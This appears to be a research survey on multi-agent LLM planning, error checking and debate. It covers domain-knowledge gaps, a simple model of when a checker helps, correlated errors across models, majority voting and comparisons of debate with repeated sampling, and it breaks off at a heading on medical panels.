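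The KnowAgent system gives a model a set of actions $E_a$ and a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$ that state which action may follow which. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, one rule lets the agent follow Search with another Search, Retrieve, Lookup or Finish. Experts supplied knowledge of each task, and GPT-4 drafted the actions and rules. The experts then removed redundancies, and GPT-4 wrote the final rules. The system puts the actions and rules into the prompt with definitions and sample plans, and the agent writes out its path so far before each new action.

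In the training stage that follows, the model attempts a set of tasks, and the system keeps the successful attempts. For HotpotQA, it keeps only those that also follow the rules. It then trains the model on these attempts and repeats the process. When the model solves the same task in two rounds, the system keeps the shorter attempt.

The best test of the action knowledge itself did not include this training. Zhu and colleagues ran the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Their baseline was ReAct, a standard prompt that makes a model alternate between reasoning and acting. When they added the action knowledge to the prompt, the success rate rose from 13.6% to 30.0% in familiar settings and from 9.7% to 38.1% in unfamiliar ones. The longer prompt also contained sample plans, so the action knowledge may not account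 for the whole gain.

On HotpotQA, the trained KnowAgent system broke an action rule in 0.35% of its actions, compared with 2.08% for ReAct, and put actions in an illogical order in 1.23%, compared with 3.54%. FireAct, a rival method that trains a model on GPT-4's attempts, is a fairer comparison because the ReAct agent had received no training on the task. In unfamiliar ALFWorld settings, KnowAgent beat FireAct by 58.7% to 50.4% with the 13-billion-parameter model, but only by 78.4% to 77.6% with the 70-billion-parameter one. In familiar settings, the larger model did slightly better with FireAct. KnowAgent may help the larger model less because that model already knows more of the rules or learns them more easily from examples.

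The quality of the supplied knowledge also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert-refined rules with rules that GPT-4 wrote by itself, the 13-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success rate barely changed, from 52.2% to 51.5%, but its HotpotQA score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 39.3 to 25.7. GPT-4 apparently wrote adequate rules for household tasks but not for searching.

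KnowAgent supports the view that missing rules cause bad plans and that supplying them helps. However, its rules describe the moves available to the agent, such as when it may use Lookup, rather than facts about an outside field, such as how damp brick behaves. It therefore provides indirect evidence about the effect of missing domain facts.

In the 2023 bomb-disposal study, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, the 50.7% cut in invalid actions came from having the agents keep a written record of their beliefs, not from giving them more domain knowledge. The prompts of the three GPT-4 agents always contained the rules of the game, including which rooms were connected and which wire cutters each agent held, but only the last two rounds of play. With the written record, the share of valid actions rose from 71.8% to 86.1%, and the average game shortened from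 28.3 rounds to 12.3. Each version ran only three times.

The record supplied no new rules, so the insulation agent would gain little from having a similar one. The agent might avoid ordering the same boards twice, but its record would only list the foil-faced boards as ordered.

*Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (2024) also focuses on the situation at each step. Its method summarizes the situation between actions in successful expert runs and stores the summaries for later retrieval. It keeps the summaries out of the agent's prompt because the extra text could cause confusion.

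Sun and colleagues tested a way of revising plans that supplied no facts about the task. On a sample of whole-plan tasks, the open model InternVL3.5-241B initially got 22.0% of plans right. This rose to 51.3% when it reviewed its own plans against a list of the six error types and rewrote them, but only to 28.7% without the list. The review with the list therefore repaired, on balance, more than a third of the failures, and in those cases the model already had enough knowledge to write a correct plan. Comments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the figure to 60.0%, but that result doesn't show whether the second model contributed facts or just found more mistakes.

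### How reliably a failure can be traced to a knowledge gap

Wang and colleagues name missing domain knowledge as one of two main causes of failure in their Minecraft tests. Their agent always succeeded at simple tasks, but at only 10% of difficult ones and never at tasks with a chain of prerequisites, such as mining iron ore. They do not report how many failures each cause produced.

Larger classifications of agent failures don't give that number either, because they mostly record where a failure appeared. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a judge model attributed 64.9% of a GPT model's failures and 46.5% of a Claude model's to planning errors. The share was 94.9% in tasks that involve acting in a physical setting. A planning error could mean that the agent didn't know a rule, forgot it or reasoned badly from it. The paper groups false assumptions, the category closest to a knowledge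 gap, with memory limits and forgetting. Together, these made up 20.8% of the GPT model's failures and 6.6% of the Claude model's.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category called "insufficient context" for cases where the model's input lacks essential information. This is closer to missing domain knowledge, but it covers missing details of the situation as well as missing rules, and a model may know from training what its input leaves out.

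Missing information is easier to measure when researchers know which text contains the answer. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) measured it for questions about stored memories. The relevant information was absent from the model's context for 3% of questions that needed a single fact and 37% of open-domain questions. The model had the information but still answered wrongly for 15% of the single-fact questions and 22% of the open-domain ones. These figures are for question answering, and the large difference between question types suggests that no single percentage would describe planning in general.

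An agent can break a rule it knows. *Aegis* (2025) found that models could apply a field's rules correctly when they saw them in isolation, but broke the same rules when the prompt contained more information. Someone reading only the failed attempt could easily mistake the error for a lack of knowledge.

Judges also need to know the field. Sun and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with human ratings of 720 plans and steps. It agreed with the humans on whether the work was correct in 92.2% of cases and on error types in 89.7%. Without the reference solution, these figures fell to 80.8% and 81.4%. The figures for error types may overstate the judge's ability, since most errors are absent from most plans and it is often easy to agree that an error is absent. The benchmark may also cover highly specialized fields poorly, as its designers acknowledge, and judges are most likely to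 lack the relevant rule in those fields.

Finding the step where a plan first went wrong is harder still. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models performed poorly on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It also describes AgentRx, a method in which a model lists conditions that a correct run should satisfy, then checks each step against them. This makes the search more systematic, but a model that lacks knowledge of trapped moisture is unlikely to include a condition about it.

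A controlled test would give better evidence than a judge's label. In the insulation case, a researcher could run the agent many times with the original request, and then add one of three sentences to it:

- the rule about vapour-tight materials;
- a reminder to consider moisture, without the rule;
- an unrelated fact of similar length.

If only the rule corrected the plan, the agent probably lacked it. If the reminder also corrected the plan, the agent probably knew the rule but hadn't recalled it. If neither corrected the plan, the agent either could not apply the rule or was failing for another reason. Adding the unrelated fact would show how much plans vary when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

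## When a second agent can catch an error

A second agent can repair a flawed plan but can also do harm by objecting to a sound one. A simple formula combines these effects to show when a review is worth having.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose a planner writes many plans, a knowledge gap spoils a share $g$ of them, and the rest are sound. A checker then reviews each plan once. The share of plans that are wrong after the review is

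$$W = g(1 - k\,d\,a) + (1-g)\,f\,b$$

where

- $k$ is the chance that the checker has the fact the planner lacks;
- $d$ is the chance that a checker with the fact notices the error;
- $a$ is the chance that the planner adopts the correction and the correction is right;
- $f$ is the chance that the checker objects to a sound plan;
- $b$ is the chance that a false objection spoils the plan.

The first term counts the flawed plans that are still flawed after review. To repair a plan, the checker must have the relevant fact and notice the error, and the planner must adopt the correction, so the probabilities of these three steps multiply. The second term counts the sound plans that become flawed through review. For example, a checker that has only partial knowledge of the rule about old brick might persuade the planner to remove a vapour-tight layer from a modern timber-frame house, where it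 belongs.

Take $g = 0.20$, $d = 0.7$, $a = 0.8$, $f = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$. These numbers are only for illustration, and none comes from an experiment. The formula becomes

$$W = 0.22 - 0.112\,k$$

If the checker has the missing fact 10% of the time, the share of wrong plans rises from 20% to about 20.9%. If it has the fact 70% of the time, the share falls to about 14.2%. A checker that always has the fact still leaves 10.8% of plans wrong. The review breaks even at

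$$k^* = \frac{(1-g)\,f\,b}{g\,d\,a} = \frac{0.02}{0.112} \approx 0.18$$

The break-even point rises as the planner gets better. If a gap spoils only 5% of plans and the other values stay the same, $k$ has to exceed about 0.85. If gaps spoil less than about 4% of plans, even a checker with every missing fact does more harm than good. A checker therefore helps a reliable planner only if it seldom raises false alarms.

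$k$ is the share of the planner's missing knowledge that the checker has, not the share of the whole field that the checker knows. Suppose a field has 100 rules, and the planner and the checker each know 80. If they lack the same 20, $k$ is 0. If the checker knows 5 of the 20 rules the planner lacks, $k$ is 0.25, and if it knows all 20, $k$ is 1. Each agent would score 80% in all three cases if tested alone.

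Extra checkers help most when their gaps in knowledge differ. Suppose three checkers review each plan, one correct objection is enough to repair it, and one harmful false objection is enough to spoil it. With $k = 0.7$ and independent gaps, the share of wrong plans falls to about 10.3%. If the three checkers always have or lack the same facts, it falls only to 13.0%, compared with 14.2% for one checker. With $k = 0.1$ and independent gaps, the share rises to 22.7%, because false objections add up faster than repairs.

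The formula leaves out plans that fail for other reasons, such as an arithmetic error. A checker can often catch those without knowing any more about the field, so a review can be worthwhile even when $k$ is close to zero. The formula also treats every plan as equally hard to check.

### Majority voting

Some systems have several agents answer separately and take the most common answer. Suppose three agents decide whether the boards may be vapour-tight, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

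If each agent is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 21.6%, so voting lowers accuracy. If the agents share all their errors, the group is right exactly as often as each member, whether that is 70% or 30% of the time.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as stated in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a majority choosing between two options becomes more likely to be right as an odd-numbered group grows, provided that its members are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. An agent that doesn't know the rule about old brick may well do worse than chance on this question, because without that rule foil-faced boards look like the best choice.

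The size of the majority matters too. For a margin of $m$ votes between independent agents that are each right with probability $p$, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m}$$

With $p = 0.7$, a 2–1 vote is right 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one agent. A 3–0 vote is right about 93% of the time, so all the gain from 70% to 78.4% comes from unanimous votes. But unanimity is good evidence only if the agents didn't all make the same mistake for the same reason.

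A knowledge gap that all agents share can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group is. Suppose 20% of tasks need a rule that no agent has, and agents get these right 10% of the time by luck. On the other tasks they are right 85% of the time. Each agent's average is still 70%, but three of them voting reach only 75.7%, even if their errors within each kind of task are independent. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the tasks that need the rule. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the error rate of a very large group approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause pushes its members below 50% accuracy.

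The same paper gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth. If $n$ agents' votes have an average correlation of $\gamma$, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

The effective number of independent agents can never exceed $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the correlation between agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The formula measures how steady the vote is, not whether the group's answer is true.

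### Three kinds of specialist

Developers call an agent a specialist for several reasons, and these have very different effects on $k$.

| Specialist | What differs from the planner | Effect on $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with a role prompt | The instructions | None for facts the model never stored. The prompt may help or hinder recall of stored ones. |
| Different or specially trained model | The trained parameters | Depends on how far the two models' gaps overlap |
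| Agent with its own documents or tools | The information it can look up | High if the source contains the fact and the agent finds it |

One system can combine a differently trained model, a role prompt and a library of building regulations. A test of the whole system then won't show which of them supplied the missing fact.

### Whether role prompts improve factual accuracy

Expert role prompts usually have a small effect on accuracy on factual questions, and sometimes a negative one. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role prompt, 68.0% with the shortest expert prompts and 66.3% with the longest, and it fell in all four subject groups. Hu et al. suggest as a possible explanation that the prompt makes the model focus on following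 instructions and recall facts less well.

The same prompts improved tone, format and safety. On one test, a "safety monitor" prompt raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. A science expert prompt raised ratings of written answers by 0.6 points out of 10. Hu and colleagues attribute this gain to a layout closer to what the judging model expected, since the prompt added no facts. An expert style without added facts could cause problems in a group of agents, because a planner may give more weight to an objection that reads like an expert's.

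In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found less negative results across nine models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas matched to the task helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving in 37% of tasks when the prompt named a focused specialism such as ancient history. When the prompt named a very narrow specialism, Gemma 2 27B got worse in 22% of tasks and improved in half as many.

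Luz de Araujo and colleagues prompted models to act as experts in the right field, a related field or an unrelated one, and in most cases found no significant ordering between the three. Averaged over all the tests, each step towards the right field raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If a role prompt gave a model access to expert knowledge, a history expert should do much better on history questions than a chess expert. Irrelevant details in the prompt, such as a name or a favourite colour, had larger effects, reducing accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

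An earlier comparison, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), also had mixed results. The best-matched expert roles beat a prompt with no role in three of four subject groups, but in computer science and law the average expert role ranked below no role.

The two more recent studies used open models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might respond differently. They also tested models on answering questions rather than on checking another agent's work. A role prompt could raise $d$ by telling the checker what to look for. An agent told to act as a damp specialist might think about moisture when it would otherwise have checked only the measurements, though this would help only if the model had stored the rule.

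### How often different models make the same mistake

A different model can have the missing fact, but models from different companies make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

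Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often, but on the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Replacing two weak agents with two strong ones will reduce errors overall, but each agent may find it harder to catch the other's remaining errors.

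These agreement rates cover only cases in which both models were wrong, so they don't measure $k$, which concerns how often the second model has the fact when the first lacks it. They are better evidence of whether a checker that lacks the fact will object anyway. A checker has no basis for objecting to a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and his colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader passed wrong answers that matched its own, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

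Different models can also invent the same detail. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied model-written code that used nonexistent parts of software libraries. Of the invented module names, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items. The paper suggests that the models had similar gaps in their training data. A developer who sees two models name the same module could easily take this as confirmation that it exists.

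Voting among real models gives much less than the jury theorem promises. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula for effective votes gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

On the first of three datasets, the majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time, allowing for differences in item difficulty. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected by chance. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

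*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to specialist work. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law without access to documents or the internet. Each model's prompt described it as an expert in Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

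The table compares majority votes with the most accurate single model in each test. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Average model | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI (9 models) | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI (9 models) | not calculated | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI (9 models) | not calculated | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law (15 models) | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

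A vote can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, because it beats the average model in the two tests where that average is available. Once a developer has tested the models in the relevant field, using the best one alone is cheaper and usually at least as accurate. Kohli's tests depend more on careful reading than on domain knowledge, and they count the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may just be different readings of ambiguous sentences.

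Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks: claims with supporting evidence, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that were either true or a common misconception. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying judgements, where 1 means that two models' errors overlap as much as their error rates allow.

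When one model judged the same item several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three barely improved on a single judgement. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error of an infinitely large group is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $p$ is each agent's accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.6, the error never falls below about 14%, however many agents vote. Across the range of correlations they measured between families of open models, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error would remain.

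A group can also use rules other than majority voting. Requiring every checker to approve a plan catches more bad plans but also blocks more good ones. Li and Hai chose the number of approvals based on the relative harm of these two mistakes, which cut the expected loss from errors by about 13% compared with majority voting. Accounting for the measured correlations brought the total reduction to 15.7%. The gain is modest, but it matters for knowledge gaps because a majority always outvotes a lone specialist who has the missing fact.

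Models' errors also overlap heavily in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives the usual figure for people as 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event can make all forecasters wrong, but this applies to people as well as models.

### Choosing a model with different gaps

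When the checker is much stronger than the planner, accuracy scores alone can be enough to show that it is useful. In the Colombian test, Cohere's Command R got 42.3% of questions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 9.5% wrong. Even if Command R also missed every question Gemini missed, Gemini would be right on at least 77% of the questions Command R got wrong. Some of those right answers would be lucky guesses, but $k$ would still be well above the break-even point in the example.

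When the stronger model is the planner, the scores don't guarantee that the checker can catch any of its errors. Claude Opus 4.5 got 13.1% of the questions wrong, so it could have missed every question that Gemini missed, or none of them. Finding out would require comparing their answers question by question. Pairing a cheap planner with a strong checker is therefore a safer way to raise $k$ than pairing two leading models, although having the strong model write the plan may work just as well.

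When two models are similarly strong, how alike their writing is gives a weak clue to whether they make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. A larger saving means the texts share more patterns. They then corrected this measure for how often each model used particular characters, and compared it with the models' errors on ten other benchmarks.

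Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. The relationship held in the same direction on all ten benchmarks after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. Two agents that phrase their answers differently may therefore still lack the same knowledge, and testing them directly on questions from the field is a better guide where possible.

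Training a model further on a field's texts could raise its $k$ in that field, because training can add facts. The benefit depends on whether those texts contain what the planner is missing. A model trained on thousands of pages about modern insulation might know much more than the planner and still lack the rule about old brick.

### What messages between agents can carry

Splitting a task between agents can also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a group whose messages all come from one agent's context has no more information than that agent.

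Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and $M$ the messages that the agents in a group pass on. If the agents compute $M$ from $C$ alone, a standard result called the data processing inequality says that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message can omit clues from the context but can't add new ones.

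The step from information to errors is short. Anyone with the full context could write the same messages and then apply whatever rule the group uses to turn them into an answer. This would reproduce the group's error rate exactly. The lowest error rate achievable from $C$ therefore can't be higher than the lowest achievable from $M$:

$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

The result assumes the best possible use of the context, and real models fall short of that. In a long document, one agent may miss an important sentence that another would have caught. Tran and Kiela allow for this by describing a degraded context, which the single agent can't fully use. In that case, the inequality no longer guarantees that the single agent is at least as good.

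To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes as it reasons before answering. Groups often use more thinking tokens than a single agent, which can make collaboration look better than it is. The tests covered four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the sequential group, a planner split the question into steps, workers solved them in order, and an aggregator wrote the answer. The role group used the same model as a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver. In the debate, two agents answered the question and criticized each other's answers. The table shows average accuracy.

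| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The groups did better at 100 tokens, a limit too low for useful reasoning in either arrangement. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, though its lead over roles and debate was under one point at the largest limits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, however, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the standard single agent at every limit from 500 upwards. Asking the single agent to consider ambiguities before answering narrowed this gap at most limits.

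The experiment only capped the number of tokens, so the systems may have used different amounts, and the counts for Gemini were approximate. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to credit collaboration itself with gains that a single agent could match by thinking for as long.

In the published breakdown of right and wrong answers, a second arrangement of the same model also seldom succeeded where the first failed. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent got 786 wrong, and the sequential group got 72 of those right, or 9%. The single agent correctly answered 15% of the questions the group got wrong. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 7% and 11%. When both arrangements were wrong, the correct answer appeared in their reasoning less than 4% of the time. A shared gap in knowledge would produce this pattern, but an early reasoning error could too.

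Groups became more useful when Tran and Kiela damaged the context. When they randomly replaced 30% of it with other words, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the sequential group was clearly ahead. Replacing words with a mask symbol had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Dividing the work may therefore help when a context is badly corrupted, by making it easier to separate relevant information from misleading information.

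### Knowledge from outside the context

The inequality requires that the agents compute every message from $C$. Suppose instead that a checker can consult a source $K$ that the planner can't see, and writes its message using both. The information available after the planner reads the message is

$$I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M \mid C)$$

The last term measures what the message adds for someone who has already read the context. It is zero if the message comes from $C$ alone and can be positive if the message draws on $K$.

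For example, suppose the local council decided last month whether old brick houses need a moisture survey before insulation work. Nothing in the planner's context indicates the decision, and both outcomes are equally likely, so the planner can only guess and is wrong half the time. A checker with the council's current rules can send the message "survey required", and a planner that follows it is always right. The message provides one bit of information about the answer that was not in $C$.

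A different model can read only $C$ and still contribute a fact from its training. The inequality still holds, because the model's message is computed from $C$, but it compares the best possible decisions. The best possible reader of the insulation request would already know how old brick behaves, and the actual planner doesn't, so the inequality doesn't show that this planner can do without the other model's knowledge.

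Some questions in the Colombian test required outside information. Several of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues judged too recent for the models' training data. No model could reliably answer more than one or two of these questions, and adding more models without the documents would have changed little. An agent given the resolution would at least have had the fact it needed.

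Having the right documents doesn't make an agent reliable. Manrique and colleagues cite tests in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search for sources before answering. For a checker with its own library, $k$ is the chance that the library contains the fact and the agent finds it. The agent must still apply the fact to the plan.

A developer could also give the documents to the planner. The documents then become part of $C$, so the inequality applies again and a second agent has no advantage in principle. A separate specialist makes more sense when the documents are too long for the planner to use well, or when the planner isn't allowed to read them, as with another organization's confidential records.

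## Tests on factual answers and stated reasoning

Most tests of collaboration count right answers, and few check the reasons given for them. An agent can choose the right option in an exam but defend it with an invented fact, which can mislead anyone who acts on the reasons. For example, an agent may choose the right boards for a wall but wrongly state that the wall is dry, and a builder who reads this may skip the moisture survey.

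### The first debate experiment

The claim that discussion makes answers more factual goes back to an experiment by Du, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but researchers still use similar designs, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that they had settled on this pattern by convention rather than by comparing it with alternatives.

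Du and colleagues had three copies of the model answer separately, then gave each copy the others' answers and asked it to use them in an updated answer. They tested this on three factual tasks: writing short biographies of 524 computer scientists, answering 100 exam questions from MMLU, and giving legal moves in a game of chess. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Arrangement | Biographies | MMLU | Chess moves |
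|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0 | 63.9 | 29.3 |
| Single agent that reviews its own answer | 68.3 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| Debate | 73.8 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

When the model was uncertain about a fact, its copies tended to give different versions of it. Discussion then removed the disputed fact or settled on one version, which was right more often than before. When all the copies gave the same answer, it was very hard to get any of them to change it. Debate therefore works mainly on errors that vary from copy to copy, and is unlikely to correct an error they all share, such as the claim that vapour-tight boards suit old brick.

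Du and colleagues also saw groups reach the right answer to a maths problem after every agent had started with a wrong one. Agents can do this without new knowledge by reworking the calculation.

The biography test was a weak measure of hallucination. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of facts from Wikipedia, and the score left out any fact that ChatGPT marked as uncertain. If an agent invented an award that the list didn't cover, the score didn't change. The MMLU result is also imprecise, since each figure has a standard error of nearly five points.

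The factual tests also had no majority vote for comparison. Du and colleagues omitted it because free-form answers are hard to compare, though a vote would have been easy on multiple-choice questions. They included one for school maths, where the single agent got 77% right, the vote 81% and the debate 85%, so voting alone achieved half of the gain from debate. In arithmetic, voting accounted for only 2 of the 15 points that debate gained.

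### Debate against repeated sampling

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) provides the missing comparison between debate and its alternatives, also mostly with GPT-3.5. One alternative, self-consistency, asks a single model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Another, Medprompt, adds worked examples and shuffles the answer options before voting. The table gives each method's best score, in per cent, on three sets of medical questions.

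| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU, clinical topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, as in Du and colleagues | 64 | 74 | 73 |
| Self-consistency | 60 | 74 | 78 |
| Medprompt | 65 | 77 | 74 |
| Single agent | 60 | 75 | 76 |

Debate beat self-consistency on one test set, tied on another and lost on the third. Each result is the best from several settings of a method, so the results overstate how well every method performs, probably most for the methods with the most settings.

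Smit and colleagues found that changing how often agents agree can improve debate. When they told the agents to agree 90% of the time, a system in which one agent had always argued against the other went from the worst method on MedQA to the best. But they had picked the 90% using a subset of the same exam questions, and more disagreement worked better on trick arithmetic. The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open model. A developer who wants this gain would have to tune the debate again for each model and task.

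Newer comparisons are just as mixed. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), Du and colleagues' form of debate beat a single answer on most datasets, but versions with opposed agents often did worse than one. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents that argue to win send misleading messages, while agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements. Their cooperative version detected errors better than earlier kinds of debate.

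### Separating agents, samples and thinking

A group can beat a single agent because its members exchange information, because it makes several attempts, or because it spends longer on the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a way to tell these apart. In simplified form, the group's gain over one answer splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{group}} - p_{\text{one}} = (p_{\text{vote}} - p_{\text{one}}) + (p_{\text{group}} - p_{\text{vote}})$$

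Here $p_{\text{one}}$ is the accuracy of a single answer and $p_{\text{vote}}$ is the accuracy of a vote among separate answers from the same model. The first bracket is the effect of making more attempts, and the second is the added effect of communication.

PACE applies this to results from a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. Debate's 4.5-point gain over a single answer combines a gain of about 7.6 points from the extra attempts with a loss of about 3.1 from the discussion. The vote used the debaters' opening answers, so it also took less computation than the debate.

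A vote with one answer per agent still uses less computation than a debate, because debaters answer several times and read one another's messages. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, counting the opening answers as a round, PACE estimates the number of separate answers that would use the same number of tokens:

$$k_{\text{tok}} = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the share of the tokens in one attempt that the model writes itself, as opposed to the prompt. With three agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, this gives $6 + 3 = 9$. A developer who wants to credit the discussion should therefore compare the debate with a vote among at least nine answers. To rule out a gain from discussion, it is enough that a cheaper baseline does as well.

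Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine published studies, five of which compared groups with both a single answer and repeated sampling. In those five, groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons but lost this advantage against repeated sampling in 53 of them. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. In Smit and colleagues' results, groups similarly matched a single answer on average but scored 2.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

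These averages are weak evidence of how often collaboration helps in general. Six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent systems, and one study supplied more than a third of the group configurations. In the studies that matched budgets, groups trailed by only 1.2 points on average, and the range that PACE predicts for a new study includes a gain for groups.

PACE also reports a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debated 250 hard exam questions over three rounds and got 56.7% right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The difference may be due to chance, but given this result, debate is unlikely to have an advantage of more than 3.5 points. The model has no mode for longer thinking, so the best evidence on longer thinking remains Tran and Kiela's comparison at equal numbers of thinking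 tokens.

In one version of the debate, each agent received messages about a different question instead of its peers' answers. Accuracy was 55.0%, less than two points lower than in the real debate, so the content of the agents' messages seems to have mattered little.

The debate did change how often the agents agreed. After it, they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Anyone who trusts unanimous answers would therefore accept more wrong ones with the debate.

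All the agents in that test saw the same question, so they had no new information to share. In a second task, each of five agents saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents with the same partial views, which used about the same number of tokens. A random choice among the four candidates would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. The debaters rarely shared their private facts, and all five mentioned all of theirs in just 6% of cases. A stronger model might share more.

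### Medical panels and what their scores leave out

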